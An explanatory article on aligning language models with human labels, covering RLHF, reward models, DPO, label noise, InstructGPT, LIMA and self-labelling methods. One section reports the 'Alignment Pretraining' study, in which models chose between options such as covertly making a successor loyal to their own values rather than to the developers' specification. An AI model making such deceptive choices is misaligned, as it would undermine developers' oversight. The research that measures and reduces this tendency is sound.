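# Why language models are still aligned with human-labelled data, and how label quality limits the result

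## Where human labels enter the making of a language model

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of unlabelled text, much of it from the web. In post-training, which covers all the later training that shapes behaviour, they change how it responds to questions and tasks. Human judgement enters mainly during post-training, in the form of labels. A label is any human judgement used as a signal for training or testing, such as an example answer, a statement that one answer is better than another, a rating, or a score against a rubric. Labellers, the people who supply these judgements, may be crowdworkers, contractors, experts or ordinary users.

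### What a base model does with a question

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining the model receives a stretch of text and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is the token that really does come next at position $t$ and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave it. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the actual text. People wrote that text, but nobody had to judge it, since the next word serves as its own answer key.

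This phase produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then a question about Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible document. Lambert also prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with a governor, a senator, an executive order, a stray search query and an encyclopaedia entry about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, named the president, gave his dates in office and stopped.

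Next-token prediction causes a more serious problem than rambling, because it rewards a model for matching everyone who wrote the training text, whatever their purpose or skill. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers about it, but the pretraining loss doesn't distinguish knowing from asserting.

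Developers call the work of closing this gap aligning the model. The word has several competing meanings. Here, a model is aligned to the extent that it acts on the intentions of its users and developers, as particular people judge them. The first half of that definition follows OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which aimed to train models to act on the user's intention, both explicit (do the task) and implicit (stay truthful, do no harm). The second half follows a qualification in the same paper. Labellers wrote some of the prompts, but many came from OpenAI's customers, and for those the labellers had to infer what the customer wanted, guided by the researchers' written instructions. The paper describes the training as matching the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and does not claim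 to have captured human values more broadly.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward

The standard way of using labels is a three-step procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became common with OpenAI's InstructGPT.

Human labels first enter in supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate, and developers continue training the base model on them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but Lambert explains that developers usually mask the prompt, so only the answer's tokens count. After this training, the model answers questions instead of extending them. But the loss treats each demonstration as the only correct text, token by token, and gives no information about which other answers would have been nearly as good and which would have been dreadful. Demonstrations are also slow to write. Rafailov and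 colleagues note that people's relative judgements of two answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

In the next step, a labeller receives a prompt and two answers from the fine-tuned model and states which is better. Labellers compare pairs rather than score each answer out of ten because people use such scales inconsistently, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give any answer a score, so that the scores predict labellers' choices. The reward model replaces the labellers in the last step, which needs scores for far more answers than developers could afford to have people read.

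To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a labeller picks $A$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If $A$ scores 1 higher, it is about 0.73, and if $A$ scores 3 higher, about 0.95. Only the gap between scores matters, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The model also assumes that each answer has a single underlying score and that labellers' choices reflect that score with some random error.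 Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works. However, it cannot represent two groups of people with opposite tastes.

The reward model itself is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. Its loss is

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_c$ is the answer that the labeller chose, $y_r$ the one that the labeller rejected, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the set. Minimising this loss means finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable.

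In the last step the language model generates its own answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

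where $D$ is now the stock of prompts, $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model (normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning), and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over answers drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of how much more probable $\pi$ makes them than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point and a small one lets it chase reward.

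This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible answers, and makes the probabilities add up to one. For any given prompt, the objective rearranges to $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The maximiser is therefore unique, a result that *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same result with the starting model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The reward only reweights the starting model's answers,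 so an answer with zero probability under that model keeps zero probability, however highly labellers would have rated it.

In this formula, labellers shape $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ through their demonstrations and $r$ through their comparisons, and the rest is computed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes instead from a program that checks whether a sum is right or whether code runs. The objective stays the same, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the source of $r$ as the only difference between RLVR and RLHF. Developers now use both. According to Lambert, the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of post-training, and RLHF is one component among several.

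Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward. The reward of an answer then equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, namely the answer's probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the starting model, plus $\beta$ times the logarithm of $Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

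$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The method is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but Lambert points out two weaknesses. The probability of both answers can fall, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the answers in the data often come from older or different models. He adds that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among DPO and its many variants.

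### One comparison, from the click to the model

The example below follows a single label through the process, using a pair of answers from Lambert. A user writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." Answer A is warm. It acknowledges the stress and suggests doing one practice run, choosing one or two main points, and then resting. Answer B bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

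When a labeller clicks on answer A rather than answer B, the simplest set-up adds one line to the dataset, containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the labeller's reasons. Suppose that the reward model currently gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5. It then predicts a choice of A with probability $\sigma(-0.3)$, or 0.43, and the loss on this line is $-\log 0.43$, about 0.85. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, here 0.57, and training pushes the gap in A's favour in proportion to it. The push would have been only 0.05 if the reward model had given A a probability of 0.95, and 0.95 if it had given A a probability of 0.05. Clicks that contradict the reward model's predictions therefore change the model most, whether the clicks are correct or mistaken.

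The same parameters score every other answer too, so this one click slightly shifts the scores of replies to other anxious users, including replies that no labeller will ever read. Suppose that after thousands of comparisons the gap between A and B settles at 1 in A's favour, which corresponds to 73% of labellers choosing A. Reinforcement learning can now begin, and it involves no further labels. To see where it leads, divide the exact solution for A by the one for B:

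$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose the starting model was three times as likely to produce B as A. With $\beta = 1$ the exponential is about 2.7, and the two answers become nearly equally likely. With $\beta = 0.5$ it is 7.4, and A becomes about two and a half times as likely as B. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000, and the model almost never produces B. Real training runs only approximate this solution, but they can still turn a preference held by 73% of labellers into something the model does almost every time.

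### Four kinds of trouble in a label

People who work with labels often call any flaw in them "noise". The term covers at least four different problems, which need different remedies.

Random errors are mistakes that each labeller makes independently of the others. For example, a labeller late in a long shift may click on the right-hand answer when they meant to click on the left-hand one. Other labellers slip on other items and in other directions, so if several people label the same item, the majority will usually be right.

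Labellers make a shared error when they tend to go wrong in the same direction. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, but many people believe that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. If most labellers believe this, they will prefer the answer that repeats it, and hiring more of them will only make the wrong answer look better established.

Ambiguity arises when the prompt or the instructions do not settle which label is right. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. A labeller who pictures a soft egg picks the answer that gives six minutes, while another who pictures a hard one picks ten. Neither has made a mistake, and they would have agreed if the question had specified soft or hard.

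Even with that extra word, labellers can still hold different views. Two of them can understand the panicking speaker in the same way, yet one wants comfort in such a moment and the other wants brisk advice. More careful reading will not make them agree, so somebody has to decide whose wish the model should follow, or whether it should adapt to the person asking.

The reward model receives none of these distinctions. If 70% of the clicks go to one answer and 30% to the other, the best-fitting reward gap under Bradley-Terry is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, whether the labellers behind the 30% were tired, had a different egg in mind or wanted something else. An error that labellers share may not show up as a split, because they agree with one another.

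## Judging what a pretrained model lacks

Labels cost money and can introduce all four of these problems, so a developer should first find out how much of what they need the model has already learned in pretraining. A base model trained on much of the web has usually learned the facts, the languages and many of the skills that users want. But because of the loss function it was trained with, it has no general tendency to give the best answer it can.

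### Why good prediction is not good answering

Take a prompt $x$, and let $p(y\mid x)$ be the share of cases in which the text $y$ follows $x$ in the kind of writing that the model trains on. The average pretraining loss on that prompt splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the writing is, and training cannot change it. The second part is zero only when $\pi$ equals $p$. A perfect base model therefore reproduces the proportions in its training text and repeats a misconception as often as the text does. A larger model or a longer training run brings $\pi$ closer to $p$ but does not change $p$.

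The proportions in $p$ come from many different writers:

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_w p(w\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,w)$$

Here $w$ is a kind of writer, and $p(w\mid x)$ is the probability that such a writer produced the text so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors write 20% of the pages that pose a certain health question and answer it correctly 95% of the time, while forum posters write the other 80% and answer it correctly half the time. The perfect predictor is right 59% of the time. If the prompt begins with the heading of a medical textbook, which raises the probability that the writer is a doctor to 90%, the same model is right about 90% of the time without learning anything new. Neither formula has a term for the kind of writer the user would want.

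Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) go further in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They define a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's documents, and hypothesise that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, because working out who is speaking helps it predict the next words. Under this hypothesis, post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of those personas. The mismatch between predicting and answering does not depend on the hypothesis being true.

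*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this mismatch with 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as the formulas predict if larger models imitate the text, including its myths, more exactly. Lin and colleagues concluded that scaling up alone was less promising than fine-tuning on an objective other than imitating text from the web.

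Those figures describe the models of 2021, and TruthfulQA has become a less reliable test since. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2025 other researchers found that test-taking tricks, such as picking the odd one out, could beat the multiple-choice version. The test's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, on which current models come close to the human score. But a small language model trained on only the answer options, without the questions, still reached 83% on the new version. Namjoo and colleagues then reduced each answer to six surface features, such as its length and the number of negations in it. A simple classifier using only these features picked the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, mostly because true answers contain more negations. They note that this is partly natural, since the right reply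 to a question about a myth is often a denial, and they have released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the features are almost useless. A high multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence of truthfulness. These problems affect the 2021 result less, because it came from answers that the models wrote themselves.

### What labels added to GPT-3

OpenAI's InstructGPT project measured how much of the gap human labels could close. The researchers started with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI sold access to through an API, and smaller versions of it. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test about sensitive and harmful content. The contractors wrote the first prompts themselves, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Most later prompts came from customers trying out an early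 InstructGPT model on a web page. About 46% of these were requests to generate text, such as a short story, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for help with brainstorming. Over 96% of the data was in English.

The labelled data was small by the standards of pretraining, with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. For each ranking, a contractor put between four and nine answers in order, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. The comparisons from one ranking are not independent judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model overfitted after a single pass when all the comparisons were shuffled into one dataset, so the researchers kept those from the same prompt together in training. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts without labels.

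The objective mismatch is visible within a single supervised training run. The fine-tuned models' loss on held-out demonstrations, which measures how well they predict a labeller's exact words, began to rise after one pass through the data. Training would normally stop there, but the researchers continued for 16 passes because the reward model's scores and the human ratings of the answers kept improving.

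In the main test, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time. Part of that lead comes from GPT-3 failing to treat the prompt as an instruction, which better prompting can fix. Two of the researchers therefore spent an hour each looking for the prefix that best made GPT-3 follow instructions. When GPT-3 was given the better of their prefixes, labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. Prompting closed a good part of the gap, but training on labelled data improved the answers further. Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

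OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the models, explains this as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. The training used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. The model could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both made up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data, which fits this explanation. Later methods for unsupervised elicitation are meant to unlock such abilities without labels.

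The 85% figure has an obvious weakness: the judges came from the same group that supplied the training data. OpenAI ran two checks. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 rather than InstructGPT. But the judges in both checks were still contractors from the same two companies, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The checks show that the model had not just learned the preferences of 40 people, but they are little evidence of what users with other backgrounds would prefer.

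Measures that depend less on taste also improved. On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied document, an answer should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 added invented content in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. The gains on TruthfulQA were smaller. Lin and Evans pointed out to OpenAI that an automatic scorer had overstated them. Human raters found improvements that the researchers call "small but significant", except in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Lin and colleagues had also selected some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, and excluding those questions reduces the gain by a couple of percentage points.

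Fine-tuning on two large public collections of tasks with correct answers worked less well than fine-tuning on human demonstrations. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, which turn existing language-processing datasets into written instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. InstructGPT had also learned from comparisons, so a fairer test is against OpenAI's model trained on demonstrations alone, which learned by imitation as the FLAN and T0 versions did. Labellers preferred the FLAN version to that model only about 30% of the time, and the T0 version about 27% of the time.

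About 13,000 prompts with suitable demonstrations beat a million less suitable examples from public datasets. OpenAI's explanation is that public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what its customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets also contain a narrower range of inputs. The comparison used prompts from OpenAI's own customers, and the result might well have been different on a classification test. A buyer of labels can still conclude that the match between the labelled tasks and the real ones matters more than the number of examples.

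Training on human labels did not make InstructGPT less biased than GPT-3 on OpenAI's measure. The researchers took pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of a person, and computed how evenly the model divided its probability between the two. An even split has the maximum entropy, 1 bit, and counts as unbiased, while a 90 to 10 split has about 0.47 bits. When the prompt asked InstructGPT to be respectful, it scored as more biased than GPT-3. The measure is crude, since a model that gives 90% of the probability to the sentence without the stereotype scores as badly as one that gives 90% to the stereotype. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the results, except that the model had become more certain in general. But the data gave them no reason to expect less bias, because the contractors were mostly ranking stories, answers and lists of ideas for helpfulness.

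InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output, about as many without that instruction, and far more when the prompt asked for toxic output. These results reflect the researchers' instruction to labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training.

The labels also seem to have introduced a fault. InstructGPT sometimes answered simple questions by listing possibilities without reaching a conclusion. The researchers suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 rambled about enlightenment and smelly feet. InstructGPT gave a nonsensical answer in the proper form, listing several theories and crediting one of them to unnamed experts.

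### Changing the text instead

If a base model reproduces the proportions in its training text, developers could try changing that text before they pay anyone to judge answers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. Web text contains a great deal about artificial intelligence, much of it about machines that deceive or seize power. They tested whether training a model on this material makes it behave like those machines when a prompt casts it as an AI.

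The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same text after removing documents that mention AI or portray intelligent machines badly, which made up about 9% of it. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Language models generated nearly 15 million of these documents, written as news articles, research papers, lectures and stories.

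The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. In one scenario, the model must design its own successor, and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or make it loyal to the model's own values while it appears to follow the specification. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 drew on textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. Afterwards, all four models went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The last column below gives the results on the 2,671 questions with the system prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

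| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | After post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI material removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The bottom row is strong evidence that pretraining text can shift what a model chooses. The effect extends to questions without matching documents and persists after post-training. Average capability scores fell modestly, by 2 to 4 points, across the versions with added text about well-behaved AI.

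The rest of the table is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that guessed without considering the options' content would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text is close to chance and does not establish that stories about rogue machines had corrupted the model. Better evidence for a harmful effect comes from extra runs that added the misaligned documents only late in training. Those base models chose the misaligned option 67% and 74% of the time. When the documents were present throughout training, however, post-training left the model less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, but they have no firm explanation and had the resources for only one run per condition.

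The gap between 34% and 9% also depends on the post-training. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, while the test was about deception and seeking power. Tice and colleagues ran the same questions, with the same system prompt, on ordinary chat models of similar size. OLMo-2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI chose the misaligned option 8% of the time, OLMo-3 7B 13%, and Meta's Llama-2 7B 19%. The comparison is loose because these models differ from the experimental ones in many ways, but it shows that a developer can reach about 9% without special pretraining documents.

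It is also unclear how well the new disposition generalizes. The successful documents closely resembled the test scenarios, and the effect was much weaker when the researchers used fiction, including classic novels rewritten to contain a steadfast AI companion. The synthetic documents barely changed the models' scores on a general personality questionnaire, and they did not protect the models from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task with tools, which models of this size could not attempt.

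In a different version of the idea, Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution, a list of guidelines for the assistant, and had a language model insert short first-person reflections based on it into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Their larger models, with 3 billion parameters, followed the constitution better and chose fewer risky options in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when the reflections were included from the start of pretraining rather than only at the end. Tice and colleagues had found that late additions gave most of the benefit. The two results may differ because Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were less similar to the training documents. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones at helping the model resist users who try to trick it into harmful answers. The gains shrank when the post-training conversations did not express the same persona, so the method still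 relied on suitable example answers after pretraining.

These methods still depend on human judgement, but it enters at a different stage. In the study by Tice and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios and both options from safety texts the researchers supplied. Several of the models that wrote the documents had themselves been post-trained. Somebody still had to decide that a good AI defers to its developers' specification when it designs a successor. Most people would accept the researchers' choice about deception, but the same technique can instil values on which people disagree. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies it to compassion for animals. Tice and colleagues leave the choice of values outside their study and warn that people with bad aims could also use the method.

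### Checks to run before buying labels

A developer can learn much of this about their own base model in a few days. They can start by collecting a few hundred prompts from the people who will use the product and sorting them by type of task. OpenAI's experience with FLAN and T0 suggests doing this before looking at any benchmark. If 60% of the prompts are requests for draft letters, the developer will learn little about which labelled data to buy from a score on multiple-choice science questions.

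The developer should then test how much prompting can fix. This means spending an hour or two writing a prefix with instructions and a few worked examples, then running a blind comparison of the model's answers with the prefix against its answers without it, or against those of an existing post-trained model. Problems that the prefix fixes need no labels, or at most a small set of demonstrations to make the fix permanent. If a model wins 71% of comparisons, estimating that rate to within 4 points takes about 500 independent judgements. A sample of fifty can mislead because its margin is about 13 points, which is enough to spot a large gap but not to rank two similar prefixes.

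For the tasks on which prompting fails, it matters whether the model ever produces a good answer. Suppose it does so with probability $q$ each time. The chance of seeing at least one good answer in $n$ samples is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each sample has a probability $q = 0.05$ of being a good answer, 50 samples will include at least one about 92% of the time. If good answers appear, the model already has the ability, and comparisons can teach it to favour them. If none appear in 50 samples, $q$ is probably below about 6%, and labellers who compare the answers will mostly be choosing between bad ones. The developer then needs demonstrations, more pretraining on the subject or a different base model. A reward model alone is a poor way to supply missing knowledge, because reinforcement learning only reweights what the starting model can already produce.

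Changing the implied writer helps a developer tell whether a model lacks a fact or is imitating people who get it wrong. The developer can put the same factual question at the top of an encyclopaedia entry, in a forum thread and in a conversation with an assistant. If the model is right in the encyclopaedia entry and wrong in the forum thread, it has learned the fact and is imitating forum writers. Labels can correct that fairly cheaply. If it gives the same wrong answer in all three settings, it may never have learned the fact, or the mistake may be so common that every kind of writer makes it, in which case the labellers may believe it too.

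Multiple-choice tests are quick to run on a base model because it does not have to write a sensible reply. The developer ends the prompt just before the letter of the answer and reads off the probability of each letter. Tice and colleagues averaged over four wordings and both orders of the options, since small models often favour whichever option comes first. The developer should compare the result with the score for guessing, which is 50% for two options, and with the score of a classifier that sees the options without the question. On the two-option TruthfulQA, counting negations and a few other surface features is enough to score 68.9%, so the same score from a language model is less impressive than it looks.

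Invented content is worth testing for separately because it is hard to notice in a fluent answer. The developer gives the model a document, asks for a summary or an answer based only on that document, and has someone mark every statement the document does not support. A hundred items are enough to distinguish a rate like GPT-3's 41% from one like InstructGPT's 21%. The marking is slow, but it doesn't require judging style, and the developer can reuse the same items after training to check whether the labels helped.

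## Deciding how much must come from people

If these checks show that the base model already has an ability, post-training only has to select it, which might take very little human judgement. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how little is enough. In 2025 a group from Anthropic and elsewhere trained a chat assistant without human labels for its training comparisons.

### How few examples are enough

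*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a strong base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated its answers as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

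Ties count in LIMA's favour in these figures, so people strictly preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. The project used fewer labels by putting more human judgement into each one, and *LIMA* lists the mental effort of constructing the 1,000 examples as its main limitation. It adds that an unlucky sample during text generation or an adversarial prompt often produced a weak answer.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, also from 2023, supports the hypothesis by comparing the token probabilities of base models with those of their aligned versions. It finds the probabilities nearly identical at most positions, with the differences mostly in stylistic words. But a count of positions can understate a change, because a different opening word can turn an answer to a dangerous request into a refusal.

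An online essay, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objected that LIMA's results included no benchmark tests. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran such tests. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Scores rose roughly as a power law,

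$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy cannot pass 100%, but it had not done so after 100 examples or after 1,000.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling. A model trained on 100 examples can therefore give well-formatted answers that are still wrong. They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%, but when GPT-4o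 compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time. A developer who relied on those comparisons would have stopped buying data too early.

However, more data is not always the solution. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems devised 1,601 methods for reducing known faults such as social bias and privacy violations. For seven of the faults, the correlation between a method's score and the size of its training set was between −0.12 and +0.11. This suggests that a developer trying to fix a behavioural fault should check what a model learns from the examples before ordering more. Adding examples to a given method could still help, because the methods compared also differed in their objectives and in how they filtered data.

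### Measuring the missing information

Part of this dispute is about words, since nobody had said what counts as "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program may use a model, the definition becomes

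$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights, $P_\theta$ a program with access to those weights, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ its length in bits. The hypothesis then claims that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model and only a short one with it.

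Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones that work. Each program contained a prompt with a few worked examples, compressed training data, or a small set of extra weights. Without a program, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. SmolLM3, a smaller model, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After ordinary post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, although the post-training data included the training sets for the two main tests.

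Both sides of the dispute can be right because the definition includes the target score. Reaching 72% takes a few hundred bytes, and the last few points may take far more. But a buyer can't use the 545-byte figure to estimate how many labels are needed, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program. They leave out the search for it, in which they drew on a full training set, tried many settings and kept whichever scored best on problems with known answers.

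A small amount of training data can also teach a model to give wrong answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied whether language models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in reverse. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made them rank chat messages in reverse. The labels, though correct, taught the model to use information it already represented in a way that worked on news but failed on chat, and only a test on chat messages could reveal this failure.

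### Letting the model label its own data

If the base model already has a concept, it may be able to apply that concept to a whole dataset without being shown any answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM uses no human labels, unlike weak-to-strong training, a related approach that uses flawed human labels to bring out a stronger model's abilities.

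The input is a list of claims, each of which could be true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". ICM looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big) \;-\; \sum_i\sum_j c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. The first sum measures mutual predictability. To compute it, ICM shows the base model every labelled claim except one, records the probability the model gives to the remaining label, and repeats this for each claim. The second sum counts contradictions, with $c$ equal to 1 when two labels cannot both be right and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$, usually 50, sets the balance between the two sums.

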